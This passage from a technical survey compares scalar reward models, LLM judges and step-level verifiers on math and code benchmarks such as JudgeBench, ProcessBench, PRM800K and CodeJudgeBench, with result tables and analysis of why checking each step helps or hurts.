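Three other tests use problems whose answers a program or a careful reader can check, and take both the correct and the wrong answers from language models. JudgeBench builds pairs from difficult existing benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench for programming. PPE, which Frick, Li and colleagues describe in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, has a correctness part with 2,555 prompts and 32 responses to each, from four models.

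The table shows the overall accuracy that Liu and colleagues report. J1 is a family of judges trained to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Verifier | Kind | JudgeBench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | Scalar scorer | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| INF-ORM (70B) | Scalar scorer | 70.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| J1-Llama (8B) | Trained judge | 42.0% | 59.2% |
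| J1-Llama (70B) | Trained judge | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar scorer | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, 40M pairs) | Scalar scorer | 83.4% | 87.2% |

Among the older verifiers, the 70B trained judge beat the 70B scalar scorer by 8.5 points on PPE but lost to it by 10.2 on JudgeBench. The 8B judge trailed ArmoRM on both tests. JudgeBench scores below 50% may reflect a stricter rule for judges that read both answers together, since such a judge can change its verdict when their order is swapped. Critique voting again gave modest gains. With 32 votes, J1's PPE score rose from 59.2% to 61.9% at 8B and from 72.9% to 73.7% at 70B.

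JudgeBench also breaks its results down by subject, and here the best judges are general reasoning models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer:

| Verifier | Kind | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 75.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning judge | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning judge | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Reasoning judge | 87.5% | 100% |
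| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2, 3B) | Scalar scorer | 87.5% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Scalar scorer | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B, 40M pairs) | Scalar scorer | 89.3% | 85.7% |

On math, the best scalar scorers and the best reasoning judge are about equally accurate. The percentages fit a test with 56 math pairs and 42 coding pairs, so the scalar scorers' 1.8-point lead on math would be a single pair. On coding, o3-mini got every pair right and the best scalar scorer missed about six. That difference is more convincing, and it makes sense if judging a program requires tracing what it does step by step.

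o3-mini also did better with more reasoning, scoring 83.4%, 85.7% and 87.5% on math and 83.3%, 92.9% and 100% on coding at low, medium and high effort. This is better evidence that written reasoning helps than a comparison between different models, because the underlying model is the same.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) replaced the original math pairs with a harder set. It sampled five solutions per problem from each of several models that were strong at math, and used majority vote to find the right answer. Each problem was then given one correct solution and three wrong ones, all checked by hand, so guessing scores 25%. Because the correct and wrong solutions come from the same pool of models, recognizing a solution's source should help little.

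In results compiled by Liu and colleagues, the scalar scorer Skywork-Reward-V2 led on math with 83.1% when trained on 40 million pairs. The version trained on 26 million pairs scored 77.6%, and INF-ORM, another scalar scorer, scored 69.9%. Among the models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.0%. Scalar scorers and judges are again close together, and both still make many mistakes.

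Wizwand's *Reward Modeling* leaderboard ranks the 40-million-pair scorer first on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. However, the reasoning judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are far more capable. The standings show that a small scalar scorer can match the judges of that period on math, but they are weak evidence of how it would compare with the best judge available now.

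High scores can also be fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested how well scorers held up when their inputs were altered. On math, most were fairly robust, but the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 was noticeably less robust on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench.

### How well paired accuracy predicts best-of-n

Best-of-n is harder than a paired test because a correct solution has to beat every wrong one in the pool. Suppose a pool has one correct candidate and 31 wrong ones, drawn independently from the same generator. If a scalar scorer ranks the correct candidate above a single wrong one with probability q, it picks the correct candidate from the pool with probability between q³¹ and q. That range is 73% to 99% when q is 99%, and 4% to 90% when q is 90%.

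The range is so wide because paired accuracy doesn't measure how the losses are spread. At the top of the range, the scorer ranks some correct solutions below every wrong one, but ranks the rest above every wrong one. At the bottom, it ranks one wrong solution in ten above the correct ones, and a pool of 31 almost always contains such a solution. A scorer with 90% paired accuracy could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to very good at selection.

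*AceMath* reports RewardBench and RewardMATH scores for six scalar scorers, along with their best-of-8 results on MATH500, so readers can compare paired tests with real selection. The best-of-8 results use candidates from eight models and are averaged over 100 random draws.

| Scalar scorer | RewardBench math pairs | RewardMATH | Best-of-8 on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 (20B) | 95.1% | 34.0% | 76.5% |
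| InternLM2 (7B) | 94.9% | 37.3% | 79.0% |
| Skywork-o1 step scorer (7B) | 78.5% | 51.3% | 86.6% |
| AceMath (7B) | 92.6% | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM (72B) | 96.0% | 68.5% | 86.6% |
| AceMath (72B) | 97.1% | 68.9% | 86.7% |

The step scorer had by far the lowest RewardBench score but was nearly the best at selection. Both InternLM2 scorers got about 95% on RewardBench but did worse at selection than majority vote, which reached 83.1%. Across the six scorers, the correlation with best-of-8 accuracy is about −0.3 for the RewardBench pairs and 0.9 for RewardMATH. Six scorers are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the difference between them is large. RewardMATH may predict selection better because its solutions are more alike in style and because its one-against-nine rule resembles best-of-n.

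Larger comparisons gave similar results. Liu and colleagues tested 31 scorers and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve results on seven newer tests. In slides on its own RMB benchmark, Fudan NLP Lab reports that best-of-n tests were generally better than paired tests at predicting the quality of models aligned with a scorer, and that RewardBench predicted it poorly.

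A real gain in paired accuracy can shrink when a verifier is used to select among many responses. When Ankner and colleagues used their verifiers to choose among 16 responses to open-ended prompts, the critique raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 points at 70B, although the 70B model had gained more in the paired test. Most of these prompts were not math problems, so the figures for math could differ.

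A well-built paired test still indicates how well a reward model will work in training. LMArena, the organization behind PPE, trained language models with different reward models and then measured how people rated the trained models. The reward models' accuracy on problems with checkable answers, averaged over all subjects, correlated well with those ratings, and math was the most predictive single subject.

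## Finding the wrong step in a solution

A verifier can rank a pair of solutions correctly without finding the error, as happened with the reciprocal problem. A stricter test is whether it can find the first wrong step. Verifiers built for this judge a solution one step at a time and usually train on step labels, which mark each step as right or wrong.

A scalar step scorer still reads the solution in a single pass, but it outputs a number rₜ at the end of each step t, which estimates the probability that the step is correct. For one solution, the loss is binary cross-entropy averaged over the steps:

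L = −(1/T′) Σ [zₜ log rₜ + (1 − zₜ) log(1 − rₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T′

The label zₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and T′ is the first wrong step, or the last step if there are no errors. Training leaves out everything after the first wrong step because correctness is hard to define there. If a step gives x = 2 when x is 3, the later algebra can be valid and still produce wrong values.

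Best-of-n needs one score per solution, so researchers combine the step scores, usually by taking their minimum or their product. The two methods can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, and another has three steps that score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95. The first has the higher minimum (0.95 to 0.70), but the second has a slightly higher product (0.63 to 0.60) despite its doubtful step, because each additional step that scores below 1 lowers the product.

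In practice, it matters little whether a solution's score is the product of its step scores or the minimum. Lee and colleagues tried both rules on 16 candidates per question from each of five generators, and the results never differed by more than half a percentage point. Averaging the step scores was up to 2.5 points worse than taking the minimum, presumably because one bad step barely changes an average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for scorers trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for the rest.

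A critique-first step verifier checks each step in writing, then marks it correct or incorrect, and normally stops at the first incorrect step. As with other critique-first verifiers, its score comes from its final verdict on the whole solution.

### PRM800K and the value of step labels

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Human labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but didn't help. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The labelers could see the final answer but not a reference solution.

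A scorer learns little from labels on obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly labeled solutions that had the wrong answer but got high scores from their current step scorer. In a simulation, each label chosen this way was about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

The resulting scalar step scorer picked a right answer from 1,860 candidates on 78.2% of the 500 held-out problems now known as MATH500. A scalar scorer trained on outcome labels only slightly outperformed majority vote. But the two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used their large step scorer to label one set of solutions both by step and as a whole. Scorers trained on the step labels were clearly better at selecting solutions. Both sets of labels reflected flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers, so the advantage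 must have come from the step labels showing where the error was.

The large step scorer was also less prone to overrating wrong solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, it did not get worse as the pool of solutions grew, whereas the outcome-trained scorer got slightly worse, which suggests that it overrated a few wrong solutions.

### ProcessBench

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test whether verifiers can locate errors. It has 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

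One problem is to find the n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its third step uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). (The correct answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).) QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, found the error by testing the rule on 30°, since cos 30° is √3/2 but cos 150° is −√3/2.

Up to five experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed only 47.8% of the time.

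The score for each collection is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes everything gets a = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0. One with a = 60% and b = 90% gets 72%. Naming the step before or after the error earns nothing.

Some misses may be disagreements about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels that mark the first unjustified step, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Over three training checkpoints, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before the one marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in labeling may explain most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test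 this.

The expert labels also show that the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This helps explain the earlier conflicting estimates, because outcome labels are fairly trustworthy on easy problems and much less so on hard ones.

The 2024 results, given as F1 scores, were:

| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
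|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | Scalar, automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained | Scalar, PRM800K labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | Written critique | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | Written critique | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
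| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the existing scalar step scorers did worse than the best prompted models. But the two Qwen2.5-Math rows, which start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, complicate this conclusion. The model averaged 19.9 when prompted for critiques and 56.5 when trained as a scalar scorer on human labels. So prompting a small model for written critiques is no substitute for training it. The reasoning models were much larger or had much more training in long reasoning, and o1-mini's lead was greatest on the hardest problems.

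### ThinkPRM: a thousand critiques

*Process Reward Models That Think* introduces ThinkPRM, a verifier trained to write out its checks. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote step-by-step critiques of PRM800K solutions, and the researchers kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. They used these critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels, to fine-tune models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that could already reason at length. For comparison, they trained scalar step scorers from the same base models on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set.

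ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench while using about 1% of the labels. The 1% figure somewhat overstates its efficiency, because its 1,000 training critiques also contain about a million tokens of a larger model's reasoning.

The same base models did much worse when the researchers only prompted them. They often tried to solve the problem from scratch, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or never gave a usable verdict. Changing a few words in the instructions could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 critiques raised the smallest model's score by more than 70 points. Such training may therefore partly teach a small model to finish the check and report it in the right form. Low scores for small prompted judges don't necessarily mean that they can't recognize the errors.

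A generative verifier can also extend its written check by reviewing it. After reviewing its own critiques of 200 Omni-MATH solutions, ThinkPRM beat the 14-billion-parameter scalar scorer by 15 F1 points. ThinkPRM trained only on math, but it also did better than the scalar scorer in other subjects. It selected correct solutions to about seven more of 86 physics questions (8 percentage points) and nine more of 200 programming problems (4.5 percentage points).

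One weakness is that once ThinkPRM marks a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. The paper calls this "step label interference".

### GenPRM: running code as part of the critique

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds code to the critique. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and then a short Python program that checks the step. After the program runs, the verifier reads the output and gives its verdict. The step's score is the probability that the verifier assigns to the verdict "Yes", given everything up to that point, including earlier checks and their outputs.

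They did without human step labels. Instead, another model finished each partial solution 32 to 128 times, and they recorded the share M of attempts that reached the right answer. The usual rule counts a step as correct if any attempt succeeds, but a capable model can repair a mistake and succeed anyway. They therefore compared the share after the step with the share before it and called the step correct if

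Mₜ / Mₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.8

Under the new rule, a step that lowers the success rate from 50% to 30% has a ratio of 0.6 and gets a negative label, although the usual rule would accept it. This change raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's ProcessBench score from 73.2 to 75.2. The researchers also discarded every solution if a language model disagreed with any of its step labels, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

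The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. The rows with eight critiques use critique voting on each step.

| Verifier | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verifier (7B), GenPRM's data | Yes or No at each step | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scalar step scorer | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scalar step scorer | 78.3 |
| GenPRM (7B), one critique | Critique with code | 75.2 |
| GenPRM (7B), eight critiques | Critique with code | 80.5 |
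| GenPRM (32B), one critique | Critique with code | 77.6 |
| GenPRM (32B), eight critiques | Critique with code | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted reasoning model | 83.7 |

The direct verifier is the fairest comparison because it used the same data, and the generative verifier scored 15.2 points higher with one written critique. Its lead over the best scalar scorer of the same size in the earlier selection tests was only 1.7 points with one critique and 7.0 with eight. Zhao and colleagues report that the gain came mainly from finding more of the errors in flawed solutions.

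The written analysis contributed more to the verifier's score than the code did. With eight critiques, a version trained to write only the analysis scored 78.8, against 80.5 for the full verifier. A version that wrote and ran code without an analysis scored 69.6. Many errors are in the set-up or the logic, and running code won't reveal them if the code makes the same false assumption as the solution.

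GenPRM's training critiques came from QwQ-32B, which scored higher with prompting alone than every version of GenPRM did. Training on these critiques brought smaller models close to QwQ-32B's score.

Scalar step scorers remain competitive in some newer work. Among the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result. Step labels may also become less of a bottleneck. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a step verifier without them, and it beat a prompted judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. These scores don't show what the strongest current models can do, since even o1-mini, which has the highest score here, dates from 2024.

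### Four verifiers from the same base models

ThinkPRM and GenPRM both check individual steps, so their results don't show whether a critique-first verifier needs step labels. Lee and colleagues tested this by training scalar and critique-first verifiers from the same base models, with a whole-solution and a step-by-step version of each.

The math verifiers were models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K with critiques written by QwQ-32B. They chose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. Both critique-first verifiers beat both scalar scorers, and critiquing the whole solution worked slightly better than critiquing it step by step. Step labels helped the scalar scorers, as Lightman and colleagues had found. The 1.5-billion-parameter scalar scorer of whole solutions did worse than majority vote.

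They then moved to MMLU-Pro, a collection of ten-choice exam questions in 14 subject areas, including law, history, engineering and math. No human step labels exist for these, so Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplied them. The table shows the results for 14-billion-parameter verifiers choosing among 16 solutions:

| Generator | Majority vote | Scalar, whole | Scalar, steps | Critique, whole | Critique, steps | Perfect selector |
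|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The whole-solution critique scored 2.0 to 5.0 points higher than the next best verifier with every generator, and it wasn't notably worse than the others in any subject. The step-by-step critique came last for three generators and second for the other two. With only two or four candidates, it came last for all five. Step labels no longer gave scalar scorers an advantage.

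The overall pattern was the same with two other base models, and the whole-solution critique also did best on GPQA's science questions. On medical and law exams, both critique-first versions clearly beat the scalar scorers. When the researchers trained a separate verifier for each subject, with much less data, the scalar scorers became much worse while the critique-first ones barely changed.

The critiques were much slower, however. Judging a solution took 0.0571 seconds with ten whole-solution critiques, 0.0306 seconds with ten step-by-step critiques and 0.0005 seconds with a scalar scorer. Lee and colleagues recommend scalar step scorers when solutions are short, labels are clean and time is limited.

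### Why checking each step did worse outside math

Part of the explanation is that a step verifier learns to reject a solution at its first error, but some solutions contain an error and still reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues found 521 such solutions among the 3,400 in ProcessBench (15.3%). Both kinds of step verifier did particularly badly on them. The larger step verifiers did worse than the smaller ones, while the whole-solution verifiers improved with size.

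Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as recoveries from earlier mistakes, while Zheng and colleagues describe them as containing process errors. A right answer can follow a real correction, a lucky guess, or an argument with a gap. Rejecting such a solution is a false alarm if the goal is to select right answers, but correct if the goal is sound reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that judging final answers and detecting wrong steps measure different properties. Lee and colleagues scored their verifiers on final answers.

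The whole-solution verifiers' success here isn't clear evidence that they recognized recoveries, because all 521 solutions have the right answer and a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. In the math experiments, the whole-solution labels also counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were. By that standard, the verifiers should have rejected these solutions too, so some of their apparent success may come from missing the errors.

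Lee and colleagues checked whether the whole-solution verifiers were just recognizing right answers. They kept the final step of each solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped sharply, and it dropped more for the 7-billion-parameter verifiers than for the smaller ones. So the verifiers were using the intermediate steps, though steps from an unrelated solution are much easier to notice than a subtle error.

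Longer solutions are also harder to verify. If a verifier judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it judges every step correctly in 90% of five-step solutions but only 55% of 30-step ones. A single misjudged step is enough to reject a correct solution.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let Δ be the difference between the logarithm of the verifier's score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct. For a scalar step scorer that multiplies its step scores over T steps,

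average of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) T

The theorem assumes that the random errors in the steps' log scores have an average variance of at least σ². Errors more than k steps apart must be uncorrelated, and closer ones must have a covariance of at least −ρ. The theorem also requires σ² > 2kρ, so that neighboring errors can't mostly cancel out. Under these conditions, the squared error grows at least in proportion to length. If the step errors are independent and typically about 10%, the combined score is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and 1.7 after 30. A sampled step-by-step critique adds variance at each step, which raises the bound.

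For whole-solution verifiers, the corresponding theorem gives an error limit that doesn't depend on solution length, mainly because it assumes that the verifiers' errors don't grow with length. That is plausible for a verifier that makes one overall judgment, but a longer solution could easily be harder to judge as a whole. The proof also assumes that if the final answer is right, every step is correct, so it excludes solutions that recover from a wrong step.

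The measurements mostly agree with the theory. On MMLU-Pro, both step verifiers lost accuracy relative to the whole-solution ones as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over majority vote was −0.61 for the step-by-step critique, −0.06 for the scalar step scorer, and 0.40 for the whole-solution critique. With so few subjects, only the −0.61 correlation is convincing.

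Filtering the training critiques makes the length problem worse. A step-by-step critique survives only if its verdicts match the labels up to the first error. If the critic and the labels agree on each step 95% of the time, a critique of a solution with five correct steps survives 77% of the time, and one with 30 survives 21%. On MMLU-Pro, 28.0% of solutions survived the step filter and 51.1% survived the whole-solution filter, compared with 13.5% and 37.0% in engineering. The step-by-step verifier therefore trained on too few long solutions, and its gain over majority vote was smallest in subjects where the filter had changed the lengths most (a correlation of −0.63). In math, the step filter had brought the lengths closer to those in the test set, which may be why the step-by-step critique did well there.

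Relaxing the filter reduced the mismatch in lengths by about a third but raised best-of-16 accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still below the whole-solution critique's 70.0%. The relaxed filter also let in more critiques with wrong step verdicts, which may have offset some of the benefit.

The machine-made step labels are probably a problem in themselves. In a different setting, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that people corrected about one in ten automatic step labels (46 of 450). When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted PRM800K's labels, the scalar step scorer's performance fell sharply, while the step-by-step critique held up well. Relabeling the MMLU-Pro steps with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the scalar step scorer from 65.6% to 66.6% and the step-by-step critique by about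 half a point. The new labels therefore closed little of the gap between the two, though nobody has run the same comparison with human step labels outside math.

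## Finding bugs in code

Majority vote doesn't work for code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore reported majority-vote results for math contests but not for LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems.

A math solution gives one answer, but a program has to give the right output for every allowed input, and a bug may affect only a few of them. Running good tests can replace a learned verifier altogether, but a buggy program can pass a test suite that covers too few inputs.

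### A bug that passes nine tests in ten

Suppose the task is to return the lowest price in a list, and a candidate solution is this Python function:

```python
def lowest(prices):
    low = prices[0]
    for i in range(1, len(prices) - 1):
        if prices[i] < low:
            low = prices[i]
    return low
```

Python numbers the prices from 0, and `range` stops just before its upper limit, so the loop would reach the last price without the `- 1`. The `- 1` makes the loop skip that price, so the function is wrong only when the last price is the lowest. If each test uses ten different prices in random order, the function passes 90% of tests. With a hundred prices, it passes 99% of tests and has a 78% chance of passing a suite of 25.

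A scalar scorer receives the whole program, including the faulty limit, but it has to combine three facts in a single pass: where `range` stops, the index of the last price, and that this task needs the last price. It can't learn that `range(1, len(prices) - 1)` is always a bug, because the same code is correct in a program that looks for local peaks by comparing each price with both neighbors.

A critique-first verifier can trace a run of the program step by step. For the prices 5, 8, 6 and 3, the loop visits only 8 and 6, so `low` stays at 5 and the program returns 5 instead of 3. For the prices 3, 8, 6 and 5, the program correctly returns 3, and the trace doesn't reveal the bug. The verifier therefore finds the bug only if it traces an input whose lowest price comes last or reasons directly about the loop's limit.

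This also affects how best to combine critiques. If each one traces a random list of four prices and has a 25% chance of finding the bug, five critiques have a 76% chance of finding it. Averaging their verdicts would still give the program a score of about 0.75. Rejecting the program after one failed trace would use the evidence better, provided that the verifier traces accurately and doesn't report false failures.

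### How much longer reasoning helps

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) tested verifiers on wrong programs, many of them nearly correct. They took 4,903 competitive programming problems with about 25 tests each, had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and ran every solution to find its pass rate, the share of tests it passes. They then built lists of two to five programs by the same generator, each with exactly one fully correct program. The verifier receives the problem and the whole list, then selects one program as correct. The test sets contain equal numbers of lists of each length, so random guessing is right (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 4 = 32.1% of the time.

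The wrong programs in easy lists pass at most half of the tests, while those in hard lists pass 70% to 90%, as the price function with ten prices does. The verifiers trained only on 50,000 easy lists from weaker generators, using reinforcement learning that rewarded them for naming the correct program. The test sets added hard lists, lists from stronger generators, and lists with misleading labels or comments.

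Some of the verifiers wrote short critiques, which were limited to about 4,000 tokens in training. Others wrote long reasoning, with a training limit of about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

| Verifier | Average, 1.5B | Average, 7B | Average, 14B | Hard lists, 1.5B | Hard lists, 7B | Hard lists, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% | 31.2% | 38.6% | 44.2% |
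| Long reasoning, 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% | 36.3% | 46.7% | 54.6% |
| Long reasoning, 8,000 tokens | 42.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% | 41.6% | 53.2% | 61.7% |
| Long reasoning, 16,000 tokens | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

For verifiers with 14 billion parameters, going from short critiques to the longest reasoning raised accuracy by 26 points on average and by 23 points on hard lists. The average gain was only 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, where the short-critique verifier did slightly worse than guessing on hard lists.

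The top and bottom rows differ in both reasoning length and starting model, since the long-reasoning verifiers started from models that had already learned to reason at length. The second row helps separate the two effects. At 14B, changing the starting model and style at the same token limit added 8.4 points, and raising the limit added another 17.9, about two-thirds of the total gain. Olmo 3, a different model family, showed a similar overall gain at 7B, from 57.3% to 76.1%.

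Voting over several responses did not improve the short critiques and helped the long-reasoning verifiers only modestly. Training data mattered more. The 14B verifier's average fell from 80.5% to 67.2% when it was trained only on its correct responses.

The misleading lists included claims that a wrong program was the competition's reference solution, and comments in the correct program that described errors it didn't contain. At 14B, these false claims lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with the longest reasoning (from 88.0% to 83.7%) and by 9.3 points with short critiques (from 63.5% to 54.2%). At 7B, long reasoning lost more than short critiques did, 9.8 points compared with 5.5. Long reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect a verifier from false claims about the code.

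Venkatkrishna and colleagues also ran an ordinary best-of-16 test on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with solutions from a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Picking a solution at random gave a correct one 15.6% of the time, and picking with the real tests raised that to 26.2%. The 14B verifier reached 18.6% with short critiques and 24.8% with the longest reasoning, which are 28% and 87% of the possible gain over random picking.

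Every verifier in these experiments writes something before its verdict. The results measure the value of longer reasoning, but they don't show how well a single pass would do, because the experiments include no scalar scorer.

### Scalar scorers and written judgments on the same programs

CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early language model that wrote about bugs. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bug detector trained on human feedback, with a reward model that could assess how severe a bug was.

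Their own benchmark does include scalar scorers. It has 5,352 pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong, based on LiveCodeBench problems. Each pair consists of two programs, two repairs of a broken program, or two test cases, one with the wrong expected output. Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the responses, so the errors are often subtle.

The scalar scorer is AceCodeRM, trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs. The other verifiers read both responses together and write before choosing:

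| Verifier | Kind | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM (7B) | Scalar scorer | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |
| AceCodeRM (32B) | Scalar scorer | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32B) | Short critique | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Long reasoning, trained as a judge | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| QwQ (32B) | Long reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
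| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

The scalar scorers barely beat chance, and short critiques helped little. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the short-critique judge averaged only 1.9 points higher than the scalar scorer, while QwQ, a reasoning model, averaged 21 points higher. Training a reasoning model as a judge didn't help, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the training data for such judges contains too little code.

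The comparison isn't quite fair to the scalar scorers, which score one program at a time, while the reasoning models read both together. Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models rate each program separately from 1 to 5. The two programs got the same rating about half the time. QwQ rated the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and it tied the remaining 46.6%. Breaking the ties at random would give it an accuracy of 69.4%, below the 76.9% it got from reading both programs but well above the larger scalar scorer's 57.8%. So reading the programs together can't account for the whole gap. Not every reasoning model did as well, and one rated the wrong program higher more often than the correct one.

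Judges that read two programs together can be biased by the order in which they appear. Swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points, so Jiang and colleagues tested every pair both ways. A scalar scorer that reads one program at a time can't have this bias.

Which model wrote the code mattered even more. Given only the code, QwQ picked the correct program in 88.2% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 61.3% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, accuracy fell from 90.5% on Claude's pairs to 72.9% on Gemini's. Style may explain some of this gap, but bugs left by a stronger coding model are probably also harder to find.

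### A benchmark on which scalar scorers lead

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, found nearly the reverse. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and covers efficiency, readability and security as well as correctness. The correctness pairs include bug fixes from GitHub, the code-sharing site, bugs that people inserted by hand, and failed contest submissions. The table gives accuracy on those pairs, with Paul and colleagues' own scorers at the top:

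| Verifier | Kind | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM (32B) | Scalar scorer | 94.3% |
| Themis-RM (8B) | Scalar scorer | 91.8% |
| CodeScaler (8B) | Scalar scorer | 87.4% |
| AceCodeRM (7B) | Scalar scorer | 82.5% |
| Nemotron GenRM (32B) | Generative verifier | 79.3% |
| R3 (14B) | Reasoning verifier | 56.8% |

The generative verifiers judged each program separately here. Paul and colleagues attribute the verifiers' weak results partly to the low resolution of scores written as text, which fits the frequent ties in the previous experiment. R3 was right on only 25% of the readability pairs, far below chance, possibly because ties counted as failures.

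Themis-RM also had an advantage because it trained on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many from the same kinds of sources as the benchmark. Its GitHub changes, though, came from different projects and earlier dates than the benchmark's. CodeScaler didn't train on this data and still beat every generative verifier in the table.

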